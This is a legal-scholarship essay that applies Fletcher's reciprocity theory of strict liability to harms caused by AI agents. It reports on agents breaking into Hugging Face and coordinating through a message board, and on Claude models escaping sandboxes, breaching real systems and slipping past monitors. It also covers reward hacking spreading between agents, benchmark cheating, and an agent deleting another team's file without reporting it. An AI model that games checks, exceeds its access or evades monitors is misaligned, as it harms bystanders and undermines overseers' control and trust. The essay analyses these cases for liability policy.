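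She sees the level of activity as the main difference. Software can contact people much faster than a human can, repeatedly and on many platforms at once. Her examples are bots that spread fake news, high-speed trading programs and attacks in which many bots flood a target with traffic. She argues that activity on this scale creates nonreciprocal risks even when the people responsible take proper care, and that strict liability should therefore apply.

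Lior is right that scale can make a risk one-sided, and Fletcher's examples of reservoirs and ships offer little guidance on this. But the number of connections an agent has does not measure how dangerous it is. An agent that sends a million weather reports has far more connections than a driverless taxi and is much safer. Weighting the connections by danger would correct this, but somebody has to choose the weights, and Lior concedes that the boundary of a network is usually subjective too. The network makes the comparison more orderly, but the comparison still depends on the judgment that critics called arbitrary.

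Part of her case for strict liability also rests on deterrence. Under negligence law, liability depends only on how carefully someone acted, whereas strict liability gives people a reason to do less of a harmful activity. Fletcher excluded such arguments from his test, so they cannot show that a risk is nonreciprocal. Other scholars reject her conclusion. Ramakrishnan, for instance, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for companies that develop and release the general-purpose models behind agents.

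### The bystander as an individual, a class or another operator

Fletcher's definition counts the risks that the particular victim imposed on the defendant. Yet he described the dangers from pets and children as reciprocal "as a class", without asking whether a particular neighbor owned a dog. In a lawsuit, the court knows who the victim is and can look at what he did. A regulator or operator applying the test before anyone is hurt has to consider what the people likely to be exposed to the risk usually do.

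Comparing classes of people instead of individuals can bring benefits into a test that should compare only risks. Fletcher imagined an ambulance that hits a pedestrian while speeding to rescue another pedestrian. Pedestrians as a class gain from fast ambulances, and he left open whether that should affect the injured pedestrian's claim. A developer could argue that bystanders as a class gain from cheaper software. If courts accepted this, the reciprocity test would start to become the cost-benefit test that Fletcher was trying to replace, so courts should consider only the risks that members of a class impose, not the benefits they receive.

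Some bystanders also run agents. Fletcher raised a similar problem when he asked whether everyone in a community had to dust crops for the risk to be reciprocal, or only half. He saw that people who did not dust crops might create an offsetting risk of the same kind through a different activity, though he was tempted to treat the risk to them as one-sided. Nor does taking part always make the risk reciprocal. If a firm's agent writes to a supplier whose own agent only sorts the supplier's files, the supplier imposes no risk on the firm in return. The risks are reciprocal if the supplier's agent writes to the firm with the same freedom and the same rate of error. The case is harder if the supplier's agent endangers only other companies, because that risk offsets the firm's only if the court pools risks across a community. Pooling becomes more tempting as agents spread.

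A supplier in a reciprocal position might try to avoid the problem by suing the developer, on whom the supplier imposes no risk. Fletcher's reading of *Elmore* suggests that this should not be enough. If the developer is held responsible for a risk that its customers impose, the court should compare the supplier with those customers. The supplier would then need to show that a defect had made this agent more dangerous than usual.

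### Coase and the two causes of harm

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) used "reciprocal" in a different sense. He objected to treating harm as something one party does to another, because protecting either party harms the other. He described a confectioner who had used noisy machinery for decades before a doctor moved in nearby. Eight years later, the doctor built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen and could not examine patients' chests over the noise. The court ordered the confectioner to stop using the machinery. Coase pointed out that the machinery would have disturbed no one if the doctor had not put his room there, and concluded that in such disputes "both parties cause the damage".

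Coase wanted to know which arrangement would produce the most value. Suppose a rancher is considering a third steer, which would destroy $3 worth of a neighboring farmer's crops. If the rancher must pay for the damage, the steer costs him an extra $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up that money. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it is worth the extra $3 to him. The liability rule changes who ends up richer but not the size of the herd. This assumes bargaining costs nothing, which is false for a bystander who does not know the agent exists.

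Coase's point that both parties cause a harm applies to AI agents too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions, and they would not have done so if the solutions had not been stored there. If that made the harm reciprocal in Fletcher's sense, almost no victim could pass his test.

But Fletcher compares the risks that people impose on each other, not the causes of a loss. In his example of a plane that crashes into a house, the house is one cause of the damage, but it posed no danger to the plane. Hugging Face's files likewise helped make the breach possible without endangering OpenAI. Almost every loss has two causes in Coase's sense, so we can't use his observation to distinguish reciprocal risks from one-sided ones.

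The objection is stronger when people disagree about who is imposing on whom. In the 1870s case *Bryant v. Lefever*, a man's neighbors rebuilt their house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, which blocked the flow of air and made his chimneys fill his house with smoke. An appeals court said he had caused the problem himself by lighting fires. Coase replied that the wall and the fires had both caused it, and that the judges could blame the fires alone only because they had already decided that the neighbors had a right to build. The reciprocity test has the same weakness, because a court must know whether the man had a right to the air before it asks whether the neighbors imposed a risk.

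An agent could raise this problem by sending a small public website so many requests that the site stops working. The agent's operator may have imposed the outage, or the site's owner may have invited it by opening a weak server to everyone. The comparison cannot begin until some other rule sets how much traffic visitors may send. This difficulty does not arise when an agent breaks into a private server or a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian.

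### The office agent with a careless user and a malicious one

Suppose a firm runs an office agent built on another company's model and lets it write to anyone without approval. An employee tells it to get every overdue invoice paid and goes on vacation. The agent confuses a debtor with a furniture maker that has almost the same name but has never dealt with the firm. It writes to the furniture maker's largest customer, saying that the furniture maker does not pay its debts, and the customer cancels a $40,000 order.

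The conduct to judge is sending third parties unreviewed claims about companies' debts. The furniture maker sends no such messages about the firm, so the risk is one-sided. The employee gave a careless instruction, but the firm had given the agent the freedom to act on it, so Kolt's rule on careless supervision supports comparing the firm's risks. On Yao's questions, the message was a means to the employee's goal and within the agent's permissions, but it was a high-risk step that nobody had confirmed. That also supports comparing the firm's risks, and perhaps the developer's.

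Fletcher's test supports making the firm pay, provided it knew or should have known that the agent sometimes made such mistakes. The developer should be liable too if it offered no way to require approval for sensitive messages, because it then helped to impose the risk. It has a much better defense if the firm switched off an approval requirement that the developer had supplied.

Now suppose the employee has a grudge against the furniture maker and orders the agent to send the same message, knowing it is false. The loss is the same, but the employee has used the agent for a deliberate attack, which Fletcher treated as a clear case of nonreciprocal risk. Kolt's rule on authorized wrongs also makes the employee responsible, and under Yao's approach the log would show that the agent did what its user wanted. Yao notes that an employer is no longer liable for an employee who abandons his job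 for purely personal reasons, so the firm might avoid liability for the false message.

Suppose a malicious employee uses a firm's agent to email a lie to a customer. Even if the employee is to blame, the firm and the agent's developer could be liable for the risk they added. However strict liability law treats misuse, the reciprocity test requires asking how much the agent added to the danger. Anyone with an ordinary email account could have sent this one lie, so the firm and the developer added little. They would have added a great deal if the agent had let the employee send tailored lies to 5,000 customers in an afternoon. They would also have added more if the malicious person were an outsider who had hidden instructions in an email that the agent read, because the outsider would have depended on the agent's weakness and the firm's permissions to reach the victim.

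In the case of the single lie, the employee may not have $40,000. Kolt's concern with resources is a reason to seek the money from the firm or the developer instead. Fletcher's theory gives no reason to make either of them pay unless that party itself exposed the furniture maker to a one-sided risk, so the furniture maker may win its case against the employee and collect nothing.

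## Measuring and comparing the two risks

The furniture maker's case was easy because the furniture maker sent out no claims about the firm's debts. Most bystanders impose some risk in return, and a court then has to work out whose risk is greater. Fletcher gave no formula for this. The obvious measure is the expected harm that each side imposes on the other in a year. If the possible harms have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and would cost L₁, L₂ and so on, the risk that A imposes on B is

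R(A→B) = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

We can calculate R(B→A) in the same way. Dividing the first figure by this one gives a ratio that measures how one-sided the risk is.

The ratio compares only the degree of the two risks, but Fletcher also wanted to compare their kind. Comparing kind has to come first, because nobody can calculate the ratio without knowing which harms to include.

### Two verdicts from one set of facts

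Suppose a firm's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, and one task in a million costs an outsider $50,000. That makes ten losses a year, or $500,000. If 100,000 outsiders share the danger equally, each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss each year, and the firm imposes $5 of expected harm on each.

The outsiders also run software, which sometimes sends the firm a duplicate order or a corrupted file. Suppose these errors cost the firm an average of 10 cents a year per outsider. If a court counts nothing else, the ratio is 50 to 1, and the risk the firm imposes is clearly one-sided.

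But outsiders can also harm the firm without any automation, by forwarding infected attachments, mistyping bank details or letting criminals take over their email accounts. Suppose each outsider imposes $4 of risk a year once the court counts every harm sent over a network, and the firm's own staff never make such mistakes. The ratio is now 1.25 to 1. Fletcher called risks reciprocal when each side exposes the other to "roughly the same degree of risk", and $5 is roughly the same as $4, so the firm owes nothing unless its agents were unusually dangerous for their type.

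Nobody behaved any differently in the second calculation. The court only described the risk more broadly, and that decided the verdict.

A defendant who wants the broad description should at least have to accept it for both sides. If the firm's staff make such mistakes, and these cost each outsider $3 a year, the firm's total rises to $8 and the ratio to 2 to 1. It is unclear whether 2 to 1 is too much, since Fletcher never said how large an excess has to be.

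### Adding up everything two people might do to each other

Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argued that Fletcher's theory does not work, partly because it would be hard to administer. Suppose a man keeps a pit bull, and his neighbor keeps only goldfish. The pit bull looks like a one-sided risk, but the neighbor may also own a tractor that could roll, a pond that could flood, a boomerang that a child could throw, and poison that could kill the dog. If people are entitled to equal security, somebody has to add up all the risks that each neighbor imposes on the other.

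Hurd directed this objection at a compensation scheme that she thought Fletcher's theory logically required, in which people would pay for the one-sided risks they imposed even if nobody got hurt. The scheme would require calculating these risks for the whole population. A court has less to calculate because it deals with two parties and an accident that has already happened.

Since Fletcher treated everyday household dangers as offsetting, a judge can also ignore them and look only for dangers that stand out. The judge doesn't need an exact total for the bystander either. In the example, the outsider's risk matters only if it could come close to $5, and a judge can often tell that it couldn't. For instance, even a pedestrian who keeps something dangerous in his garden poses less risk to a driverless taxi company than its taxis pose to him.

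The shortcut of assuming that everything else cancels out fails when the bystander's risk could plausibly be either 10 cents or $4, because the assumption would then settle the case without evidence. But Hurd gave this difficulty of cost and proof only limited weight. She reserved "damning" for her conceptual objection, which is about whether the two sums mean anything.

### Whose estimate of the probability to use

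Hurd pointed out that if the physical world is deterministic, at least at the scale of everyday events, everything that happens was always going to happen. A bullet that misses someone's head by an inch could then never have hit it. On this view, a probability describes what somebody knows about the world, so it varies with the person estimating it.

The two parties to a lawsuit know different things, so if a court estimated each party's risk from that party's own knowledge, the two estimates would not be comparable. Hurd saw no reason to judge either party by what the other knew. The alternative is to estimate both risks from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who knows more than the parties but not everything. Hurd asked why it should count against a defendant that this observer would have found his risk one-sided, when the defendant could not have known it.

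The gap between estimates can be large for AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on four incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the exercises had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic admitted that it had not foreseen misbehavior this serious from its pre-release checks. Suppose the firm in the example had likewise trusted its own tests, and had estimated from them that only one task in 100 million would cause a loss. It would then have put the risk it imposed on each outsider at 5 cents a year, half of what each outsider imposed on it through faulty automation.

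The best reply is to use the probability that the evidence supported at the time, including evidence a careful investigator could have gathered. The court would apply this standard to both sides as of the same date, so the two figures would be comparable. This is a choice of standpoint, as Hurd said any estimate must be, and a good reason for it is that a bystander's claim to security should not shrink because the firm tested poorly.

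The firm may still argue that it could not have known. That excuse falls under the second step of Fletcher's test, though Hurd doubted that his theory could allow excuses at all. She read it as requiring people to give up unjust gains, and someone who takes another person's umbrella by an innocent mistake still has to return it. But Fletcher based the victim's claim on equal security, not on the defendant's gain, so he could consistently excuse a defendant who had infringed that security.

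The expected-harm test also requires probabilities, so determinism is no special problem for reciprocity. Hurd could answer that a negligence court needs only the standpoint of a reasonable person in the defendant's position, whereas a reciprocity court needs a standpoint that suits both parties. That difference is real, but a shared standard of evidence mostly solves the problem it creates.

### Sorting risks into kinds

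Hurd's other conceptual argument is stronger. She accepted that some probabilities are objective because they come from counting. If clouds of a certain type have brought rain one time in ten, a 10% chance of rain is as sound as any other scientific finding. But a frequency always concerns a type of event, and somebody has to choose the type. A judge assessing the risk from a rottweiler could count rottweiler bites, dog bites, animal bites, wounds from sharp objects, physical injuries or all harms.

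Resemblance does not settle the choice, because any two things are alike and different in countless ways. Hurd imagined one neighbor who keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that tends to pounce from high places, and another who hangs heavy safes over the sidewalk. Both impose "risks from above", but so do golfers and people who keep pigeons.

Fletcher himself recognized that whether two risks are of the same kind depends on how abstractly they are described. If one man plays baseball in the street and another hunts quail in the woods behind his house, both send objects through the air, so one could argue that their risks are of the same kind. "Determining the appropriate level of abstraction is patently a matter of judgment", he wrote, adding that this judgment requires metaphors and images, which few people would consider precise. Hurd was puzzled that Fletcher did not abandon the theory after conceding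 this.

She thought it absurd to put a contract killer with a machine gun in the same class as a child throwing a frisbee. But sharing a class would not make their risks reciprocal, because the killer's risk is far greater in degree. Broad classes cause problems mainly when the degrees are closer, as with the firm and the outsiders, where including or excluding a few dollars of risk changes the result.

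One reply is to sort risks into whatever types the accident statistics use. Hurd answered that verdicts would then "turn on the accidents of data collection". The statistics on AI agents support her. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of complaints from public posts, lists 3,607 incidents and rates 3.4% of them as severe. A language model sorted the complaints by what the agent did, into categories such as overeagerness, destructive actions and unauthorized access. None of these categories separates losses to outsiders from losses to the agent's own user. They would also be hard to apply to the risks that a furniture maker, for example, imposes in return. The complaints are unverified, and they can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

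Even with careful counting, the estimated rate depends on which records are included. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs of its models. It later searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. This search confirmed a fourth incident, which added a seventh run, and found no others as serious. The rate was one run in 23,500 by the first count and one in 69 million by the second. If the firm's agents caused losses at the first rate, the firm would impose about $213 a year on each outsider. At the second rate it would impose about 7 cents, which is less than the 10 cents it faced in return. Neither rate predicts what a commercial agent would do, but the two come from largely the same events and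 differ by a factor of about 3,000 because the second total includes far more records.

A better reply is that the theory aims at equal security, which is about what people stand to lose, so a court should sort risks by the loss rather than by its cause. This fits Fletcher's view that it is easy to say the risk from one person's dog offsets the risk from another's backyard barbecue, though a bite and a fire have little in common except that either could injure a neighbor. By this standard, an infected attachment and an agent's false message belong together if both cost a business money, which supports the firm's broader description of the risks. But Fletcher also thought it mattered that the miners in *Rylands* were not used to the danger of a reservoir, and a court that gives weight to unfamiliarity may want to treat the risks from agents as a separate category.

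Fletcher also defended his approach by arguing that people who weigh costs against benefits seem precise only because they leave out remote consequences they cannot foresee. He was right about that, but the imprecision of their method doesn't excuse the imprecision of his, and the problem may be worse for one method than the other. In the example, the choice of description changed the ratio by a factor of 40.

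The most useful approach is to try every description that a reasonable person might propose and see whether the verdict changes. The verdict stays the same for the driverless taxi and the pedestrian, because the taxi imposes the greater risk whether the court counts collisions, injuries on the street or physical injuries of all kinds. It probably also stays the same for the Hugging Face breach, since Hugging Face posed little danger to OpenAI whether the court counts break-ins, harms sent over a network or financial losses. But the liability of the firm in the example depends on which description the court picks. Hurd's objection succeeds in cases like this, because the reciprocity test alone doesn't settle the verdict and the court needs some other reason for choosing a description.

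### Many copies failing together

The example has so far used an average of ten losses a year, which could come from ten unrelated mistakes or from one rare disaster.

If each task has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the yearly total will stay fairly close to ten. In 99 years out of 100 the firm would cause no more than 18 losses, worth $900,000. Now suppose instead that all the agents share a flaw that a certain kind of input sets off. Such an input has a 1% chance of appearing each year, and when it does, 1,000 tasks go wrong before anyone can stop the agents. The average is still ten losses a year, and the expected harm to each outsider is still $5. But the outsiders now lose nothing in most years and $50 million in about one year out of 100.

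Copies of a model are prone to fail together because they have learned the same things. An input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others, whereas a firm's employees differ in their training and habits and are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Anthropic reported a small example in which Claude Opus 4.7 had the task of attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, with no contact between them, the model attacked the real company.

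Agents can also influence one another to misbehave. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the Hugging Face breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated through a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents could cheat on a task by passing an automated check without doing the work properly. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, with 34% of agents cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These experiments measured cheating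 on tests, not harm to strangers. But if harmful behavior spreads in a similar way, one probability for every agent would be too high for most groups and far too low for a group in which the behavior had spread.

The reciprocity test does not account for any of this, because it compares two parties at a time. Each outsider has the same one-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 whether the agents fail separately or together, so the ratio stays at 50 to 1. Yet the outsiders are worse off if the agents fail together, because a firm that can pay $900,000 in damages may be unable to pay $50 million, leaving most victims without compensation.

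A court could treat the danger of a mass failure as a different kind of risk from the scattered mistakes that outsiders make. That would fit Fletcher's phrase "different in order", although none of his examples involves a mass failure. The court would need to know how much harm the agents could do in a bad year as well as in an average one.

Shared flaws also make a good safety record less reassuring. Suppose the firm's agents complete 10 million tasks in a year without causing a loss. If failures are independent, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below three in 10 million, well under the one in a million that the example assumes. But if failures come from a shared flaw, 10 million tasks under similar conditions may amount to only a few independent trials. A flaw that surfaces once a century has a 99% chance of causing no losses in a given year, so a year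 without losses is almost no evidence of safety.

### What current tests of agents measure

The one-in-a-million figure in the example is invented, and published tests of agents do not provide a real one. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

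Most of this cheating would hurt the person who set the task, by passing off bad work as good, but some of it would hurt others. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That is closer to harming a bystander, but the test counts it together with cheats that affect only the user.

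In November, Anthropic tested how often agents leave their sandbox, the closed environment meant to limit which files and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful for the task outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models did. Simple safeguards, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

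In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. But few companies will ask an office agent to hack into a network, especially with its safeguards off.

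Estimating a bystander's risk from such results requires multiplying three probabilities: that a task puts the agent in a tempting situation, that the agent then misbehaves, and that the misbehavior harms an outsider. Suppose that one task in 10,000 is tempting and that a quarter of all misbehavior harms an outsider. An agent that misbehaves in 4% of tempting situations then causes one loss per million tasks, as in the example. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate, the firm would impose an expected loss of $1 a year on each outsider instead of $5, and at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate it would impose about $78. The tests measure only the second probability, and if tempting situations were ten times rarer than assumed, all these amounts would be ten times smaller.

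Test results can also understate the danger. UK AISI, which ran the hacking exercise, treats its figures on cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some of it. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the most serious of its four incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the exercise as only a simulation. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library and 15 outside systems installed it, so one bad run can harm many bystanders. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build tests that represent how a model behaves in ordinary use.

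One can compare a driverless car's crashes with the miles it has driven. To calculate a comparable rate for office agents, operators would have to record how many tasks their agents carry out and how much harm those tasks cause outsiders. Until they do, any ratio for an office agent will rest largely on guesses.

The existing tests are more useful at the second step of Fletcher's theory. They rank models by how readily the models cross boundaries, and the rankings are public. A firm that deployed a model with a 62.8% cheating rate, when others scored below 2%, could hardly claim it had no way of knowing about the risk.

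## Choosing the background and deciding when a risk is novel

Anyone who lives among other people has to put up with some danger from them, and an operator can argue that its agents impose no more than this ordinary danger. Whether this is true depends on the background of accepted risk, which changes as agents spread. A risk that seemed one-sided when three firms in a city ran agents may seem ordinary when every firm does.

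### Common usage and communities of risk

US law sets the background mainly by common usage. Under the current Restatement, courts impose strict liability only on activities that are uncommon and that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. The Restatement calls an activity common if "a large fraction of the people in the community" undertake it, and gives driving as an example. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) presumes that hunting would count too. About 17.7 million Americans, roughly one in 18, hunted with firearms in 2015, so a "large fraction" may be far short of a majority.

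An activity can be common even if only one company does it, as long as it is pervasive. A court may treat piping gas as common because the gas company's pipes run all over town, even though no resident pipes gas. Courts have also described operating a dam, storing petroleum and setting off fireworks as common, but they have disagreed about spraying pesticides.

For Fletcher, the background consists of the risks people impose on one another. He thought uncommon activities were likely to be one-sided because few people take part in them. But a common activity can be one-sided too. A leaking gas pipe can destroy a resident's house, while the resident poses no comparable risk to the gas company. A driverless taxi company could be in the same position, with cars on every street of a city where nobody else runs one.

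Common usage thus depends on how widespread an activity is, whereas reciprocity depends on whether the victim contributes to the danger. Drivers form what Fletcher calls a community of risk because each driver imposes about as much danger on others as he faces from them, no matter how grave that danger is.

### How cars and aircraft became ordinary

Courts did not always treat machines on the road as ordinary. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court held the owner of a steam traction engine liable for a haystack that its sparks had set on fire. In a passage quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the court said that anyone who uses a "dangerous machine" should pay for the damage it does, and that the machine ought to be suppressed if it does not earn enough to cover that damage.

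American courts were more lenient toward cars. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), the Georgia Court of Appeals refused to class them with ferocious animals, reasoning that a car is usually harmless until somebody drives it. Well under 1% of Americans owned a car at the time, so the court almost certainly wasn't relying on how common cars were. The common usage rule appeared only in 1938, in the first Restatement, and gave a new reason for a result that courts had already reached about cars. Shavell reviewed 163 American strict liability cases decided up to that year and found none that stated the rule.

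American drivers still owe nothing to a pedestrian they injure unless they were negligent. In 1930, however, France's highest court held a department store liable after its delivery truck struck a girl, although nobody could show that the driver had been careless. A country can therefore accept cars as part of ordinary life and still make their owners pay for injuries without proof of carelessness. The reasoning in *Lewis* also applies poorly to AI agents, because an agent chooses many of its own steps and has no driver to blame.

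Aircraft started under a stricter rule. Open Casebook, an online legal textbook, gives riding in a hot air balloon soon after its invention as a classic case for strict liability. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a New York court made a balloonist who landed in a vegetable garden pay for the damage, including what the crowd trampled when it rushed in after him. The 1938 Restatement applied strict liability to flying because of its stage of development at the time. The later draft that Fletcher relied on kept strict liability for damage on the ground.

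The courts instead moved toward requiring negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Co.* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court declined to follow the Restatement and required proof of negligence from a landowner whose property was hit by a plane. Shavell cites a 1992 article that found negligence had become the norm in suits over ground damage.

Flying had become much safer and more common by then, but the risk was still one-sided because people on the ground posed no danger to planes. Fletcher listed both driving and flights overhead among the useful activities that impose one-sided risks on the people around them. An operator can therefore cite cars and planes to argue that the law may come to treat agents as ordinary, but these precedents do not show that a risk becomes reciprocal just because more people impose it.

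### If everyone runs an agent

AI users do not all impose the same risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe imposes almost no risk on strangers, because only the person asking sees the answer. Someone who runs an agent that writes to strangers or changes their software does impose a risk on them. For this purpose, the person who asks for a recipe and the person who doesn't use AI at all are both like the homeowner under a flight path.

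A court could therefore learn very little about reciprocity from a survey showing that most people use AI. It would need to know how many of the people exposed to an operator's agents run agents that act on outsiders, and how much those agents do. If one person in 18 ran such agents, the same share of the population that hunts, a court might call the activity common even though the other 17 imposed no such risk on anyone.

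Even if everyone used AI agents, not every risk would be reciprocal. The firm in the earlier example carried out 100 tasks a year for every outsider exposed to its agents, and imposed $5 of expected harm on each. Suppose that every outsider also runs an equally reliable agent, which deals with the firm ten times a year and whose mistakes are just as costly. Each outsider then imposes 50 cents of expected harm on the firm, a tenth of what the firm imposes on them.

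As agents spread, two firms of similar size whose agents deal with each other about equally often would lose their claims to compensation from each other, unless one firm's agent was unusually dangerous. A household that ran no agent would keep its claim, as would a small business whose agent did little.

Ramakrishnan sees a different problem, in the law rather than in Fletcher's theory. Some scholars would limit strict liability to harm from an AI model's abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that such capabilities will probably spread as more developers learn to build them. It will then be harder to argue that developing these models is uncommon, which the current Restatement requires for strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that his company's newest model, which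 was very good at hacking, was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and Chinese models that anyone could download to match it within a year and a half.

The forecast is plausible, but the legal conclusion depends on which activity a court counts. Fifty companies that develop hacking models are not a large fraction of any community. To reach that conclusion, a court would have to count everyone who uses the models, or decide that the developers' work had become pervasive in the way gas pipes are. Courts have stretched the category often enough that one could do so here.

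Under the reciprocity test, it would make no difference how common such agents became. If ten companies had agents capable of breaking into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would be in more danger than when one company did, but it would pose no greater threat to any of them. Its claim against whichever company broke in would be as strong as before. The common usage rule, by contrast, could take away a victim's protection as the danger grew.

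### Steven Shavell's argument against the rule

Shavell, a law professor and economist at Harvard, thinks the common usage rule is a mistake because strict liability helps prevent accidents. Strict liability gives a firm a reason to cut back on a harmful activity, as Lior also argued. It also gives the firm a reason to take precautions that a court would never find out about, such as better training, because the firm pays for any harm they would have prevented.

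These benefits are greatest when an activity remains dangerous despite reasonable care, because there is more harm left to prevent. Shavell therefore agrees with courts that they should look for serious danger before imposing strict liability.

He then asks why it should matter how many others carry on the same activity. Suppose a blasting firm can spend $1,000 on a barrier that would prevent $5,000 of expected harm. If the firm has to pay for the harm, it will build the barrier whether it is the only blaster in the state or one of hundreds. So if strict liability is worth imposing on one such firm, it is worth imposing on all of them.

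Shavell adds that exempting common activities is especially bad for society because they cause harm so often. Vehicle accidents in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians in 2015 and injured about 70,000. If keeping a poisonous snake is as dangerous to the neighbors as driving is to cyclists, society would be better off exempting the few snake owners than the millions of drivers.

*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes a similar case and adds that negligence law does too little to steer people toward safer ways of doing the same thing, such as keeping a poodle instead of a rottweiler. An operator makes that sort of choice when it picks a model for its agents.

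One weakness in the argument concerns victims. Someone who expects full compensation has less reason to take precautions that a court cannot check. Shavell thinks this hardly matters for pedestrians, who have better reasons not to get hit by a car, but he concedes that it could matter when only property is at stake. Many of the losses from office agents are financial. A supplier that could always recover from the agent's operator might not bother to verify a suspicious message. Strict liability as Shavell describes it would still let the operator point to carelessness by the victim, but only carelessness that a court could detect. (He would deal with the loss of benefits to the public through subsidies.)

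Shavell notes that Fletcher's reciprocity theory supports strict liability for railroads, gas companies and other common businesses that endanger the public, although the common usage rule protects them. A defender of reciprocity can therefore agree with Shavell about a good deal, but they disagree about risks that really are mutual.

In Shavell's example, the farmers in a community all burn their fields to clear brush, and the fires sometimes spread to a neighbor's land. Each farmer loses $500 a year to other people's fires. A precaution costing $100 per farmer would prevent these losses, but courts cannot tell who has taken it, so nobody takes it under negligence law. If the farmers were strictly liable, they would all take it, and each would be $400 a year better off. Fletcher's theory rules out strict liability here because the risks are reciprocal.

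Fletcher could reply that the effect on the farmers' behavior has nothing to do with what one farmer owes another. No farmer has less security than his neighbors, so none has a grievance against them, and the legislature can require the precaution if it wants to. This reply is internally consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with his own principle that people are entitled to "the maximum amount" of equal security. The farmers would also be equally secure under strict liability, and more secure than they are without it.

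The reciprocity theorist would do better to keep the principle and give up the claim that mutual risks never justify strict liability. That would mean considering how a rule changes people's behavior, which Fletcher wanted to keep out of the first step of his test. But keeping the claim would rule out strict liability even if two firms' agents endangered each other equally and strict liability would lead both firms to install a cheap safeguard that no court could monitor. The symmetry of the risk would be a poor reason to leave both firms less safe.

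### Whether novelty matters in itself

Fletcher thought it mattered that the miners in *Rylands* were not used to the danger of a reservoir. This makes some sense, because people learn to protect themselves against familiar dangers. Shavell gives the example of a homeowner trimming a hedge with a power tool. Passersby know what the tool can do and keep their distance. But if a tenant keeps a poisonous snake, the neighbors may not know about it, or may think an escape too unlikely to prepare for.

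Some scholars have used this point to defend the common usage rule. Shavell answers that it shows only that a common activity may not be very dangerous. If cars injure many cyclists on a scenic road even though the cyclists know all about cars, their familiarity is no reason to deny them compensation.

The same reasoning applies to novelty. If people fail to guard against an agent because it is unfamiliar, more of its mistakes will cause harm, which raises the expected harm. A court that has already included this increase in its estimate should not add more because the technology is new, since that would count the same danger twice.

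A risk's novelty does not seem to determine whether it is one-sided. If two similar firms start using the same new agent on the same day, and the agents deal only with each other, the risk is unfamiliar to both firms but mutual. Cars, by contrast, have posed a one-sided risk to pedestrians for more than a century. Novelty is a useful warning sign, since few people take part in a new activity at first, but the court still has to compare the risks that the parties impose on each other.

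Unfamiliarity can make a risk more one-sided for a while, though, because a firm that runs agents learns to recognize their mistakes before outsiders do. Suppose the firm catches half of the false messages that other people's agents send it, while an outsider catches none. Even if the two exchange the same number of false messages, the outsider suffers twice as much harm. The difference should shrink as outsiders gain experience, although a new model that fails in unfamiliar ways could widen it again.

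### How judges treated a self-driving taxi

Courts may also react to novelty for bad reasons. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at judicial education conferences. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either the human driver's eyes or the self-driving car's sensors. The facts were otherwise the same, and judges who read about the self-driving car learned that such cars had accident rates similar to those of human-driven cars.

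One group of 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi's side and the pedestrian, who had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone. On average, they assigned the taxi's side 52% of the fault when the taxi drove itself and 43% when a person drove. The split affected whether the pedestrian would recover anything, because in the judges' states a victim who is mostly to blame gets nothing. Two-thirds of the judges would have let her recover something from the self-driving taxi's owner, compared with about half when a person was driving.

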